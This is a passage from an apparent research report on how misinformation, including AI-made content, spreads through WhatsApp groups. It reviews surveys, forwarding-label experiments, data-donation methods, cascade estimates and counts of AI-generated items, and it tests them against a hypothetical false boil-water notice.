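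Survey results are more encouraging. Rossini and colleagues found that people were more likely to correct others, and to be corrected, on WhatsApp than on Facebook, and suggested that close relationships make correction feel safer. Kuru and colleagues' results on trust point the same way. But both teams relied on people's own accounts of how often they correct others, and the Indian interviews suggest that people overstate this. Countries may also differ, and correcting a friend may be much easier than correcting an uncle. According to a National University of Singapore summary of a survey in the same three countries, older people in Turkey and the United States said they corrected others less often. At least in those two countries, then, the people whom others hesitate to correct are also less likely to correct others.

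A resident can challenge a tap-water notice by posting the water company's denial, without criticizing anyone's politics. Trials of corrections can test whether reading such a reply changes members' minds.

### What people make of the forwarding labels

WhatsApp's labels are meant to remind readers that the sender didn't write the message. Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels lower trust. *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?* reports their experiment and interviews in Singapore.

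In the experiment, 266 people each saw two messages about homosexuality, a divisive subject in Singapore, one with a "forwarded" label and one without. They rated the labelled message 3.27 out of 7 for credibility and the other 3.47. The paper gives a p-value of 0.002 for this difference, but its test value implies about 0.04. Both are below the usual cut-off for statistical significance. *Bandwagon of suspicion*, a thesis that also used 266 people in Singapore, probably the same ones, reports that a weaker version of the label lowered credibility compared with no label.

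A fifth of a point is a small drop, and the messages expressed opinions on topics most people already had a view on. The label might have a larger effect on a factual notice, where it reminds the reader that the sender has no first-hand knowledge. It might also have no effect if nobody notices it. A few of the people Tandoc and colleagues interviewed noticed the labels only when the researchers mentioned them.

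The 64 people in the interviews and focus groups interpreted the labels differently. Some became more careful, as WhatsApp intended. Others thought a forwarded message was more reliable because nobody had altered it, particularly when it came from work or a university. One took the double arrow on a message "forwarded many times" as a sign of reliability, since so many people had passed it on. If people read the label this way, it would help a false notice spread instead of slowing it.

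Many of the reactions were about the sender. Some people found forwarding lazy or insincere, and a few thought copying and pasting showed more effort. Older participants were pleased to be thought of. Participants also considered the label alongside what they knew of the sender, and took it as a warning when that person had a record of passing on falsehoods. The label also made correction easier, because a reader could call the message false without calling the sender a liar.

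### Where polished text could matter

If people mainly trust senders, the wording of a hoax matters most at the start. Readers in a large public group have no reason to trust a stranger who posts the Northgate notice, so the text has to persuade at least one of them to pass it on to people who know her. After that, each reader gets it from someone they know. This is an inference, since none of the surveys or interviews compared machine-written with human-written messages or tracked a message from a stranger into a closed group.

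It would greatly reduce what polish is worth. In the earlier example, wording that made every reader 10% more likely to forward the notice raised its average reach from 5 groups to 8.3. Suppose the better wording works only in the first group. That group then passes the notice to 0.88 others on average, and each of those starts an ordinary cascade of 5:

1 + 0.88 × 5 = 5.4

The notice wins over less than half of a group. Its wording may also be lost entirely once people begin to retell it. Paris and Pasquetto's participants preferred voice messages to typing, and a resident who records the warning for her parents replaces the hoaxer's careful phrasing with her own words.

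The first argument against the inference concerns notices that imitate official documents. The mother may see the water company as the source and her sister as only the messenger, so the text and layout would have to convince every new reader, and polish would matter each time. The BBC experiment supports this. But people made such imitations before language models existed. Vaccari and colleagues describe a video with BBC-style graphics about a nuclear war between Russia and NATO, which spread on WhatsApp in 2018. A company had made it to test its clients' reactions to a disaster and had marked it as fiction, but the copies that circulated lacked the disclaimer. The video spread again in 2022.

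The forwarding label could also draw readers' attention back to the wording, because it tells them that their friend didn't write the message. A pasted copy has no label, so it looks like the friend's own words, and stiff official prose might seem odd. A chatbot can write the warning just as easily in a neighbour's casual style, which could be more useful for a pasted message.

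## Observation of what spreads in closed groups

Surveys and interviews record what people remember and are willing to admit. To find out what people pass on, researchers need to see real messages, which WhatsApp can't supply. Researchers can instead join groups open to anyone, ask members to share messages from their own groups, or study what people send to fact-checkers. All three methods are poor at catching local falsehoods, such as a false notice about one town's water.

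### Joining public groups

To collect messages from public groups, researchers search the web for openly posted invitation links, then use software to join the groups and save what members post. Most organisers of the groups studied in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* were local community leaders or people linked to political parties.

Many people belong to these groups. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 survey in which more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to a public group promoting a political party. But people may watch what they say in front of strangers, and those who join a group to argue about an election are a poor sample of those who would warn a neighbour about unsafe water.

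Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida (2021), in *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp*, studied 155 Brazilian political groups over six weeks around the 2018 general election. Each week, the ten people who shared the most misinformation accounted for between 8% and 26% of it, although the ten changed a lot over time. If a few habitual sharers do much of the forwarding in other groups too, there are fewer people for better wording to persuade. Nobre and colleagues identified misinformation by comparing messages with claims that fact-checkers had already rejected, so they would have missed any false message that no fact-checker had seen.

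The estimate that up to 13% of images in Indian public groups were false or misleading has the same origin. For Garimella and Eckles's preprint of *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), three journalists labelled 2,500 images. Old pictures taken out of context, memes and doctored photographs made up more than 70% of the false ones. In the published version, the 13% estimate falls to around 10%. Both estimates come from political groups around an election. Still, an old picture with a new caption resembles last spring's boil-water notice, and both can be reused without AI.

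### Donated messages

Data donation lets researchers study groups they can't join. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard built the tool used to gather the largest collections of donated messages. It skips groups with fewer than six members, removes names and phone numbers, and blurs faces.

Only the donor consents to sharing the group's messages. Chauchard and Garimella (2023) call this person a "gateway user" and list the other members' lack of consent among the method's privacy problems. *Synopsis* adds that software that finds and deletes phone numbers and addresses by their pattern will miss personal details that follow no pattern.

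Donors also choose which groups to share, and they may leave out those that embarrass them. Nemani and Garimella (2026), in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, suspect that volunteers are better with technology, or more willing to share, than other users. These collections also contain no one-to-one chats.

Party workers can also open some groups to researchers. In *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, Chauchard and Garimella describe nine months of pictures from 533 groups that party workers maintained. They coded around 40,000 of the pictures. The collection is good evidence of what parties send out, but it shows little about what neighbours send each other.

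### What tiplines catch

A tipline receives only messages that somebody doubted, and only from people who know about it, but it can collect messages from chats that no researcher has joined.

Kazemi and colleagues compared a tipline from India's 2019 general election with messages from more than 5,000 public groups over the same four months. The tipline received 157,995 messages. These included 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, but only 23% of the texts shared that often. Tiplines therefore seem weaker at catching text, the sort of message this report is about, although reworded text is also harder for software to match than pictures are.

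Among the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the monitored public groups. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these images had first circulated in private chats and small groups. They may also have circulated in public groups that nobody was monitoring.

People were already producing many versions of a popular hoax before chatbots. One false claim told voters missing from the electoral roll that they could demand a "challenge vote". People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 different versions and five languages. Across all the checkable claims, the 9,604 submissions contained 2,536 different texts, so most were exact copies of another.

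On average, half the tips about a claim arrived within five hours and 90% within 128 hours, or just over five days. Shahi and Hale's *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* covers 580 text claims that 451 people sent to six fact-checking organisations between March and May 2021. Fact-checkers took an average of 2.92 days to publish a verdict. If a Northgate resident sent in the boil-water notice on Tuesday evening, an answer at that speed would arrive late on Friday, when the notice was about to expire. The average also excludes tips that nobody answered.

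Fact-checkers gave about 66% of the 580 claims a verdict such as "out of scope" or "inconclusive". Of the 196 they could settle, 58 were true. People were therefore wrong to doubt a message fairly often, which is a reason not to count every tipline submission as a falsehood.

### Counting messages without reading them

Newer tools are designed to limit what researchers see. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) describes an iPhone app that lets users choose limited content to share. The developers tested it with ten people in the United States. The app is called URL-Extractor-App, so it probably collects web links and would miss local notices that contain none, such as the Northgate message.

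*Synopsis* describes a system that keeps donated messages unreadable even to the people who store them. Software turns each message into 500 numbers that represent its meaning, and several servers hold these in encrypted form. A journalist types a question, such as how many messages mention unsafe tap water, and receives a count of messages with a similar meaning. The system adds a small random error to the count, so that including or leaving out any one message makes almost no difference to the answer. This protection is called differential privacy.

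Precise questions use up a limited allowance, because someone who could ask endlessly would eventually average out the errors. Rougher questions are unlimited but tend to overcount. On 34,024 Hindi messages, a query took about 30 seconds and the precise mode was more than 94% accurate on test tasks. The method suits big trends better than local notices, because an error of two or three messages hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but could hide a notice that appeared four times. A journalist also has to know what to ask about.

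### Rebuilding a cascade from one group in fifty

None of these methods follows a message from group to group. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, by Yuxin Liu, M. Amin Rahimian and Kiran Garimella, tries to reconstruct the route from donated data. The team randomly chose ten districts of Uttar Pradesh, then ten villages in each, and recruited 3,500 donors to match the local mix of age, caste and religion, though not gender. The donated data covered 5,953 groups, with a median of 104 members, and included more than 5.1 million messages from October 2023 to June 2024.

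A professional fact-checker then examined 2,019 items from the first three months, all tagged "forwarded many times". The fact-checker labeled 401 as misinformation and 1,149 as ordinary viral content, such as greetings, adverts, religious messages and news. The remaining messages in the collection have no label.

The researchers could see when a message first appeared in a donated group, but not which group it came from. They had to infer that from timing. Suppose the Northgate notice appears in the school group at 7 p.m., the building group at 9 p.m. and the church group at 10 p.m. Their model makes a direct link less likely as the gap grows, in proportion to:

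e^(−gap/α)

The parameter α sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the time gap grows. If α is two hours, the one-hour gap from building to church scores 0.61 and the three-hour gap from school to church scores 0.22, so the building group is the likelier source. The algorithm does this for all messages at once, so two groups that often receive the same messages in quick succession look connected. It also allows for sources outside the donated groups.

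This gives a cascade with most of its groups missing. To estimate the whole, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella assumed that a complete cascade is a regular tree in which every group passes the message to b new groups, for h steps. Breadth in their results means b, not the largest number of groups reached at any one step. If b and h are both 2, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 groups.

The researchers then assumed that each group in the tree had a 2% chance of being donated. Donors made up about 1% of each village, and most shared around 90% of their groups. The researchers doubled the 1% because a group becomes visible if any of its members donates. For any b and h, they could calculate what a 2% sample of the tree should look like on average, and they chose the values whose expected sample was closest to the one they observed.

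### Why small gaps compound

The number of groups in such a tree is:

(b^(h + 1) − 1) / (b − 1)

The last column applies this formula to the average breadth and depth of each kind of message.

| Kind of message | Breadth (b) | Depth (h) | Groups implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | about 770 |
| Ordinary viral items | 3.47 | 4.77 | about 530 |
| Unlabelled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | about 170 |

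Misinformation cascades are about 45% larger than those of ordinary viral items. Their breadth is only 6% greater, but that difference compounds at every step, reaching about a third after nearly five steps. Their slightly greater depth accounts for most of the rest. In the Northgate example, a 10% improvement in wording compounded in the same way into a 67% increase in reach.

The reproduction number is lower than the breadth of 3.68 because it also counts the groups at the end of the tree, which pass the message to nobody. A finished cascade of 770 groups has 769 passes from one group to another, an average of just under one per group.

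Liu, Rahimian and Garimella estimate, partly from group sizes, that harmful messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda) have about five times the reach of normal messages. Much of that difference comes from how they chose the items, because the fact-checker looked for misinformation only among items that had already spread widely, whereas most of the unlabelled messages had not. The fairer comparison is with ordinary viral items. Harmful messages as a whole have nearly twice their reach, and the advantage is smaller for misinformation alone.

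### How far to trust the estimate

The relative gap between misinformation and ordinary viral items stays about the same when the 2% assumption changes. If the researchers saw 1% of groups, the formula implies about 1,570 groups for misinformation and 1,080 for ordinary viral items. If they saw 5%, it implies about 310 and 210. The misinformation figure is roughly 45% higher in both cases, so the ratio is much more reliable than the totals.

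The 2% figure is doubtful because a group's chance of being seen depends on where its members live. If 1% of villagers donated, a group of 104 people from one sampled village would have about a 65% chance of including a donor, while a group with no members in the sampled villages would have no chance. Assuming 2% for every group could therefore badly inflate estimates for local messages. If a notice reached ten groups in one sampled village and the researchers saw six of them, they would estimate that it had reached 300.

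Another reason for caution is that the method gives messages with a forwarding count of zero a breadth of 2.79 and a depth of 4.47, which implies about 150 groups. Some may be adverts that one person posted in many groups, or pasted text that had lost its count. But the researchers also dropped every message they saw in only one group. This removes most messages that never spread, so the rest will look widespread however far they actually travelled.

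In simulations with known answers, the method was off by at most 6% on breadth and 3% on depth for long cascades. For shorter ones, with a true depth of around six, it overestimated depth by 17% to 25%. The real cascades were estimated to be even shallower, at under five steps, and misinformation and ordinary viral items differed in depth by only 2%. That comparison still holds if the error is the same for both kinds, but nobody has checked whether it is.

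Misinformation may spread more widely for reasons other than its falsehood. In data from a village in the neighbouring state of Jharkhand, false items were mostly political or religious, and political messages may have organised people behind them. If the same is true in Uttar Pradesh, the subject or the organisation may explain the wider spread, and a false message about tap water might spread no further than a true one.

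### Text, pictures and video

Liu, Rahimian and Garimella found almost no difference in spread between text and images. Text had a breadth of 2.84 and a depth of 4.49, against 2.81 and 4.48 for images. Video spread somewhat further, at 3.06 and 4.59. After allowing for format and forwarding count, misinformation was still associated with about 0.33 more breadth, and video with about 0.04 more.

On this evidence, a typed notice is not at a disadvantage. Nemani and Garimella's findings are less favourable. They collected 5.5 million messages from 3,127 donors and 4,818 groups in the same state between April and September 2024, and about 1% of messages overall carried the "forwarded many times" label.

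| Topic | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.10% | 1.43% | 10.32% |
| Health | 0.75% | 1.19% | 8.87% |
| Education | 0.33% | 0.45% | 2.55% |
| Environment | 0.19% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The two results are compatible because Liu, Rahimian and Garimella kept only messages that had reached at least two of their groups, while Nemani and Garimella counted all messages. Text may travel about as far as pictures once it leaves its first group, but it leaves less often. Pasting text resets the forwarding count, which could account for part of the difference. Messages about jobs and education seldom carried the label, and Nemani and Garimella conclude that messages on practical subjects mostly circulate locally.

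Neither study compared AI-made messages with ones that people made, although other work has counted AI-made items in the same Indian data.

### False items in India, Indonesia and Colombia

The proportion of widely spread content that is false seems to vary between countries. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected highly forwarded messages from 31 men in the Jharkhand village, 74 Indonesian university students and 75 people in Colombia. These small groups of volunteers don't represent their countries.

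| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Highly forwarded items | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Misinformation | 26% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| Local or regional information | 8.5% | 32.7% | 21.6% |

Part of the gap between Indonesia and Colombia comes from different coding rules. The Indonesian annotator counted unverifiable posts as misinformation, while the Colombian team left out unverifiable local reports, such as those about accidents, crimes and missing people. Applying the Indonesian rule in Colombia would have raised the Colombian figure, perhaps by a lot.

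Even careful annotators disagree about such labels. Nemani and Garimella had at least three local people judge each item. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was between 0.3 and 0.5 for most labels, and some treated as routine what the researchers thought clearly false. Automatic labelling of misleading claims also scored poorly, at 0.26 out of 1, though the models tested were mostly small open-weight ones that newer models have since surpassed.

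Garimella and colleagues found that other group members challenged two of the 275 false items in the three countries, although fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275. This is far less correction than people report in surveys, but it fits the Indian interviews in which hardly anyone could recall an example of correction. Members could still have corrected senders in private messages, which the tool would not have collected.

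### Local news and local warnings

The Colombian data contain the best evidence on practical local messages. Just over a fifth of the highly forwarded items, or about 130, gave regional information, including road closures, protests, accidents, missing pets and stolen vehicles. This category also included announcements of service suspensions, which are close to boil-water notices. People shared these items in family, student and political groups as well as in groups for local news. Practical local messages can therefore pass through five or more forwards, at least in Colombia. In the Jharkhand village, by contrast, most regional items were about demands for jobs.

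The number of Colombian items that were false is unknown. Of the 64 the team classified as misinformation, about 20 were frightening alerts or conspiracy theories, and only four were national or regional news with false claims. The real number of false local notices is probably higher, because the team left out local reports it couldn't check.

A hoax warning can seem local in many places at once. Since 2016, people in Latin America have passed on messages that escaped convicts are abducting children, often with photographs of the supposed criminals. The warning kept reappearing in the Colombian groups, sometimes in altered form, even though fact-checkers had repeatedly debunked it. It also turned up in groups far apart on the same day. The hoax survived without needing a machine to adapt it to each town, though a machine could make adapting it quicker.

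The Indian tiplines received a few local notices too. One warned that 276 newspaper sellers in Jaipur had tested positive for coronavirus and told readers to take care when handling the paper. The fact-checkers' recorded response was "please send more". Another correctly announced a weekend lockdown in the state of Madhya Pradesh. Shahi and Hale didn't count local notices separately, and neither did Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, who placed local news among the ordinary viral items.

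Most notices like the one in Northgate would never appear in such data. In the worked example, the original notice reached five groups on average. If each group has a 2% chance of being visible, the chance of seeing a five-group cascade in at least one group is about 10%. The cascade method needs to see it in at least two groups, and the chance of that is about one in 260. For a cascade of 100 groups, the chance would be 60%.

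## Measurements of AI-made content in circulation

Researchers who can see a message in a private group still have to work out whether AI made it. Few teams have tried, and most of them counted only pictures and videos. Researchers know much less about AI-written text, which matters for the Northgate notice because it is 17 words of plain text.

### Counts from private groups

The earliest count comes from villages in northern and central India. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella collected messages from about 400 volunteers in more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups, then checked by hand more than 2,000 items labeled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, less than 0.6%, were AI-made. They included pictures of a gleaming railway station passed off as a new one in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk insulting Muslims. Others were inspirational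 clips and soft pornography, so not all were falsehoods.

Garimella and Chauchard (2024) reported a similar figure in *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, published in *Nature*. Fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%, contained AI-made material. The two counts cover the same months and seem to draw on the same data, so the second doesn't confirm the first. Garimella and Chauchard also saw no significant rise in such material during India's general election in spring 2024.

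Fact-checkers reached similar conclusions about that election. According to Tech Policy Press, Google's Project Shakti found that 2% of the stories it reviewed involved AI. Most false items were "cheapfakes", real pictures or footage with crude edits or wrong descriptions. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2024), staff at a WhatsApp tipline for suspected AI audio and video saw fewer deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) and more ordinary videos with a synthetic voice added.

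The autumn 2023 counts are now three years old, and Garimella suspected that AI tools still worked poorly in Hindi at the time. The counts also cover only highly forwarded items, so they would miss most hoax notices tailored to single districts. A newer count is possible using the 74,037 highly forwarded messages collected for *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, which run to June 2024. That study sorted the messages by subject and truthfulness, but not by whether a machine made them.

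Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, analysed 22,384 messages from 6,283 people in 47 open and closed political groups. The paper describes the groups as "saturated" with convincing AI-made content but gives no count of AI-made items. Research assistants sorted messages into factual, misleading and false, and software called MyFactChecker compared claims with fact-check databases and classified their emotional tone. Neither step can show whether a machine made a message.

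The AI examples in the paper are mostly videos of famous people. One shows Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ruling party won, and others show Donald Trump and the rapper Eminem backing opposition parties. Researchers can identify such videos without a detector because the events never happened, but they can't identify an ordinary AI-written text message this way. Gondwe also reports that, of all the false or misleading messages, whether AI-made or not, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity, and 27% imitated journalism.

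The audience figures are also doubtful. Gondwe says the Eminem video reached more than 173,000 viewers, and notes that this is an upper limit based on group sizes and reposts. But even if all 47 groups had 1,024 members, WhatsApp's maximum at the time, they would have only about 48,000 memberships in total. The figure must include groups outside the study or count the same members again with each repost.

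Gondwe's account of how the Trump video spread is more useful. The video went from a group of more than 500 people to five other groups, through three people who belonged to more than one. These three acted like the hubs in the mathematical models. Gondwe chose the case as an illustration and doesn't present it as typical.

### Why AI text is so hard to count

Fact-checkers usually recognise AI pictures and videos by their faults, such as a soldier with three hands. Some image generators also add an invisible watermark that special software can read. Short text messages seldom contain either clue.

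Garimella's paper is inconsistent about text. Its introduction reports no detectable AI text, but its limitations section says the search covered only images and video. The *Nature* article also left out text and audio. This is a large omission, because *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that 68.8% of 53,389 messages from one Indian village were text, 28.2% were images and 3% were videos. Even human-made images may have machine-written captions.

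*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users accurately detect AI text in articles. They notice predictable sentence patterns, faultless grammar and tidy, optimistic conclusions. These clues would help little with a boil-water notice, which has no conclusion and is supposed to be formal and grammatically correct.

Software can check far more text than people can, but when AI text is rare, many of the posts it flags may be false alarms. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran two detectors on social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. The detectors flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from early 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the posts flagged in 2021 were probably false alarms or machine translations.

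The real share can be estimated from the flagged share. Let p be the share of posts that a machine wrote, c the share of those that the detectors catch, and f the share of human posts that they wrongly flag:

flagged share = c × p + f × (1 − p)

In tests on social media posts, the detectors caught about 50% of machine-written texts. If humans wrote every post from 2021, the false-alarm rate f is 0.93%, and the formula gives a machine-written share p of about 1.9% for 2023 and 2.5% for early 2024. These estimates are close to the raw figures only because the false alarms and the missed texts roughly cancel out. About half of the posts flagged in 2023 would be human-written.

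Macko and colleagues are more confident in the flagged posts because at least 93% of the texts flagged in their tests were machine-written. But machines had written at least half of the texts in those tests, so there were far fewer human texts to flag by mistake. The detectors also flagged a larger share of false posts (1.36%) than of true ones (0.76%), but the true posts flagged were only about six out of 786, too few to support a comparison.

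Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many messages are hoaxes, because people use AI for honest messages too. In a November 2024 survey of 647 Americans, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that 45.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. AI-written text in a Northgate residents' group would most likely come from a neighbour who had asked a chatbot to polish a true announcement.

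### Higher and newer figures from public platforms

More recent counts come from fact-checkers and public platforms, and they are much higher than the Indian ones. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network that pools the work of fact-checkers, reported that 210 of 1,722 fact-checks in October 2025 concerned AI-made content, a share of 12% that it called a record (EDMO, 2025). By December the figure was 252 of 1,605, or about 16% (EDMO, 2026). In Britain, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found that confirmed or suspected AI cases made up 24% of the output of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, between January 2025 and March 2026. A year earlier the share would have been 8%.

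Agência Brasil (2026) reports that the Brazilian fact-checkers at Lupa reviewed 1,294 fact-checks from around the world, in at least ten languages, and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026.

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading widely, could do harm or teach a useful lesson, and they drop many that they can't settle, so the claims they check aren't a random sample of falsehoods. The share of fact-checks that involve AI could therefore rise partly because editors find those cases more interesting, or because watermarks make them easier to prove.

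Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) avoids some of this bias by sampling posts in proportion to their views. The team searched six platforms for posts on five subjects, including health and migration, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025, and drew 500 posts from each platform in each country. Fact-checkers judged about 25% of the TikTok sample false or misleading, and 24% of those posts were AI-made. On YouTube, the figures were about 12% and 19%.

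Multiplying the two TikTok figures suggests that AI-made falsehoods received about 6% of views in the sample. Their share of all TikTok views is probably smaller, because the researchers searched for contentious subjects and deliberately included terms common in false claims.

| Source | What it counted | Period | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Chauchard | Viral WhatsApp messages, checking images and video | August–October 2023 | About 1% |
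| Macko and colleagues | Text of fact-checked social media posts | Early 2024 | 2.15% flagged |
| EDMO | European fact-checks | December 2025 | About 16% |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Full Fact's fact-checks | January 2025–March 2026 | 24%, including suspected cases |
| Science Feedback | False or misleading TikTok posts, weighted by views | October 2025 | 24% |

These shares don't form a single trend, because they cover different platforms and kinds of content. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that about 12% of images and about 1% of texts in posts on X about the 2024 US election were AI-made. People may have found AI pictures more useful, or the detection software may have missed more of the AI-written text. Still, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that AI writing rose sharply on three social media platforms from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's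 release.

### What Full Fact's cases consisted of

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 Full Fact fact-checks from those 15 months that mentioned AI as a possible source. Full Fact was certain of AI's role in only 33 of them, and called it "almost certain" or similar in another 13. In the rest, it described AI's role as likely or possible, or gave no clear judgement. The items included AI-made videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. In 68 cases, visible or audible glitches helped to identify AI.

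The researchers then asked whether each item could cause a specific harm, such as a financial loss, a health risk or street violence. They judged that 46 could, while 66 had little or no such potential:

| Reason for little or no potential harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The claim was only slightly inaccurate | 17 |
| The subject was trivial | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Those who believed it lacked the means or motive to act | 6 |

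This is a judgement of potential harm rather than a record of actual harm. By the same tests, the Northgate notice would pose more risk than many of these videos, because it concerns something important and anyone with a kettle can act on it. Its effect would therefore depend mainly on how many people believed it.

### Do AI-made posts spread further?

Unlike WhatsApp, public platforms also show how often people share a post. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note, a user-written correction that X displays once people with differing views rate it helpful. Based on the notes, GPT-4 Turbo classified 4,577 of the posts, about 5%, as AI-made.

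After adjusting for differences in accounts and media type, AI-made posts had 34% more likes, 11% more retweets and 10% more views than other misleading posts. Retweets and views were higher by almost the same proportion, so people who saw an AI-made post were apparently hardly more likely to retweet it. X's ranking system may have shown these posts to more people, perhaps because of the likes.

The sorting of posts was unreliable. Three research assistants checked 400 posts and judged that 75% of those in the AI group were AI-made, as were 22% of those in the other, larger group. If they were right, the larger group contained most of the AI-made posts, and the comparison probably understates any real difference. However, agreement among the assistants was only fair.

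Drolsbach and Pröllochs also conclude that AI-made posts were slightly less believable, based on ratings of 3,000 posts by GPT-4 Turbo, not human readers. The model rated 45% of AI-made posts highly believable, against 42% of the others, but also put more of them in the lowest category (32% against 30%). Scoring low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 gives practically identical averages of 2.13 for AI-made posts and 2.12 for the others.

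The paper also says AI-made posts came more often from smaller accounts, yet it reports an average of about 951,000 followers for AI-made posts and 586,000 for the others. A few very large accounts could have raised the first average, so the typical account might still be small, but the reported figures don't show whether it was.

More than nine in ten AI-made posts contained an image or video, and most of the rest linked to one. AI-made posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment and much less likely to be about health. These results therefore provide little evidence about text-only health warnings, such as one about tap water.

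In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score how heavily AI had written or edited 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a post scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts, it received 1.5% more reactions and comments. Because the study compared posts by the same author, the difference can't be explained by AI users having bigger followings, but people may also use AI more for the posts they care about most.

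Most of that advantage came from features that people can give a post without AI. Length explained about 60% of it, having fewer links explained 34%, and asking readers to comment, share or follow explained another 5%. After Wu and colleagues controlled for all ten features they measured, the remaining association between AI and engagement was close to zero. The Northgate notice already includes such a request ("Please tell elderly neighbours"), which anyone could have written without AI.

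The study did not directly examine falsehoods or forwarding. Its data included no share counts, and the researchers excluded posts under 50 words because the detector couldn't score them reliably. That removed about 29% of the collected posts, and it would have removed the Northgate notice too.

### Feeds and chats

On X, TikTok or LinkedIn, a ranking system chooses much of what each person sees. If a post attracts likes and comments, the system may show it to strangers, who add more, so a small advantage in appeal can grow without anybody deciding to pass the post on. In a WhatsApp group, every member receives each message, and reactions don't send it anywhere else. It spreads further only when someone forwards or retypes it.

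For this reason, the 34% rise in likes on X is a poor guide to private chats. The 11% rise in retweets is a better one, but it measures sharing with followers rather than with relatives or neighbours.

Public platforms also pay people to attract attention. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible YouTube channels with low credibility appeared to earn money from their videos. These payments give people a reason to produce AI videos in bulk, whether or not they care what viewers believe. A person who posts a false boil-water notice in a parents' group earns nothing when others forward it, unless the notice is part of a fraud.

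The two systems still affect each other. Gondwe found copies of the South African deepfakes on TikTok and YouTube as well as in WhatsApp groups, and more people can forward a video once a ranking system has made it popular. A text about Northgate's water is less likely to spread this way because it interests few people outside the district.

Platforms can label AI-made posts in a feed but not in a chat they cannot read. Even in feeds, only 16.5% of the AI-made falsehoods in Science Feedback's sample carried a visible label.

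### Does a cheaper supply of falsehoods matter?

Researchers disagree about whether AI will increase the harm from false information or mostly replace older ways of producing it. In Garimella's summary, some, including Emilio Ferrara in a 2023 paper, argue that cheap tools let many more people make harmful content. Others, including Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in a paper from the same year, argue that such fears are overblown because people could already make convincing falsehoods, and distributing them was the harder part.

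The sceptics' case rests on the idea that people have limited attention, which the economist Herbert Simon set out in 1971 and Gleeson and colleagues built into their model of retweeting. If extra messages mostly compete for the same readers, a falsehood's reach depends on demand for it and access to an audience. Garimella argues that India's ruling party had little need for AI because it already had people to write messages and a network of groups to spread them.

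The Indian counts support this view because almost none of the viral pictures and videos were made with AI tools, even though the tools had been free for months. The false "challenge vote" claim also supports it, since people had already produced 213 versions by 2019. On LinkedIn, ordinary features such as length accounted for most of AI's advantage. But the Indian data are from 2023 and leave out text, so they are weak evidence about AI-written messages in 2026.

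The strongest evidence on the other side is the rising share of AI content since then. But AI could be replacing falsehoods that people would otherwise have made by hand, so a better test is whether falsehoods as a whole take up more attention. Science Feedback's measurements in spring and October 2025 allow a rough version of this test.

On TikTok, the share of views going to false or misleading posts rose from about 20% in the spring to 25%. AI-made posts accounted for about 6 points of the later figure, and other posts for the remaining 19. If none of the spring's falsehoods were AI-made, human-made ones held almost steady and AI added to the total. But some must have been AI-made, and the spring measurement did not count them separately, so the size of AI's addition is unknown. YouTube's share also rose, from about 8.5% to 12%, while the shares on Facebook, X and Instagram stayed roughly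 level. A few months of data from two video platforms can't establish the cause, but they are evidence against the idea that AI-made falsehoods have merely replaced older kinds there.

A report on the Dutch election of October 2025, summarised by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), found that some deepfake posts received 23 times the engagement of ordinary political posts, although AI content was scarce overall. This doesn't show how much engagement a typical deepfake gets, because the most successful posts of any kind would beat the average by a wide margin.

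Limited attention may constrain false local notices less than political falsehoods. Voters see many political messages a day, but Northgate residents rarely see a warning about their water, so a false one has little direct competition. Notices for different districts also don't compete with one another. Macko and colleagues mention a similar argument, that the overlooked danger is in the "long tail" of narrow subjects and places that few people wrote falsehoods about before.

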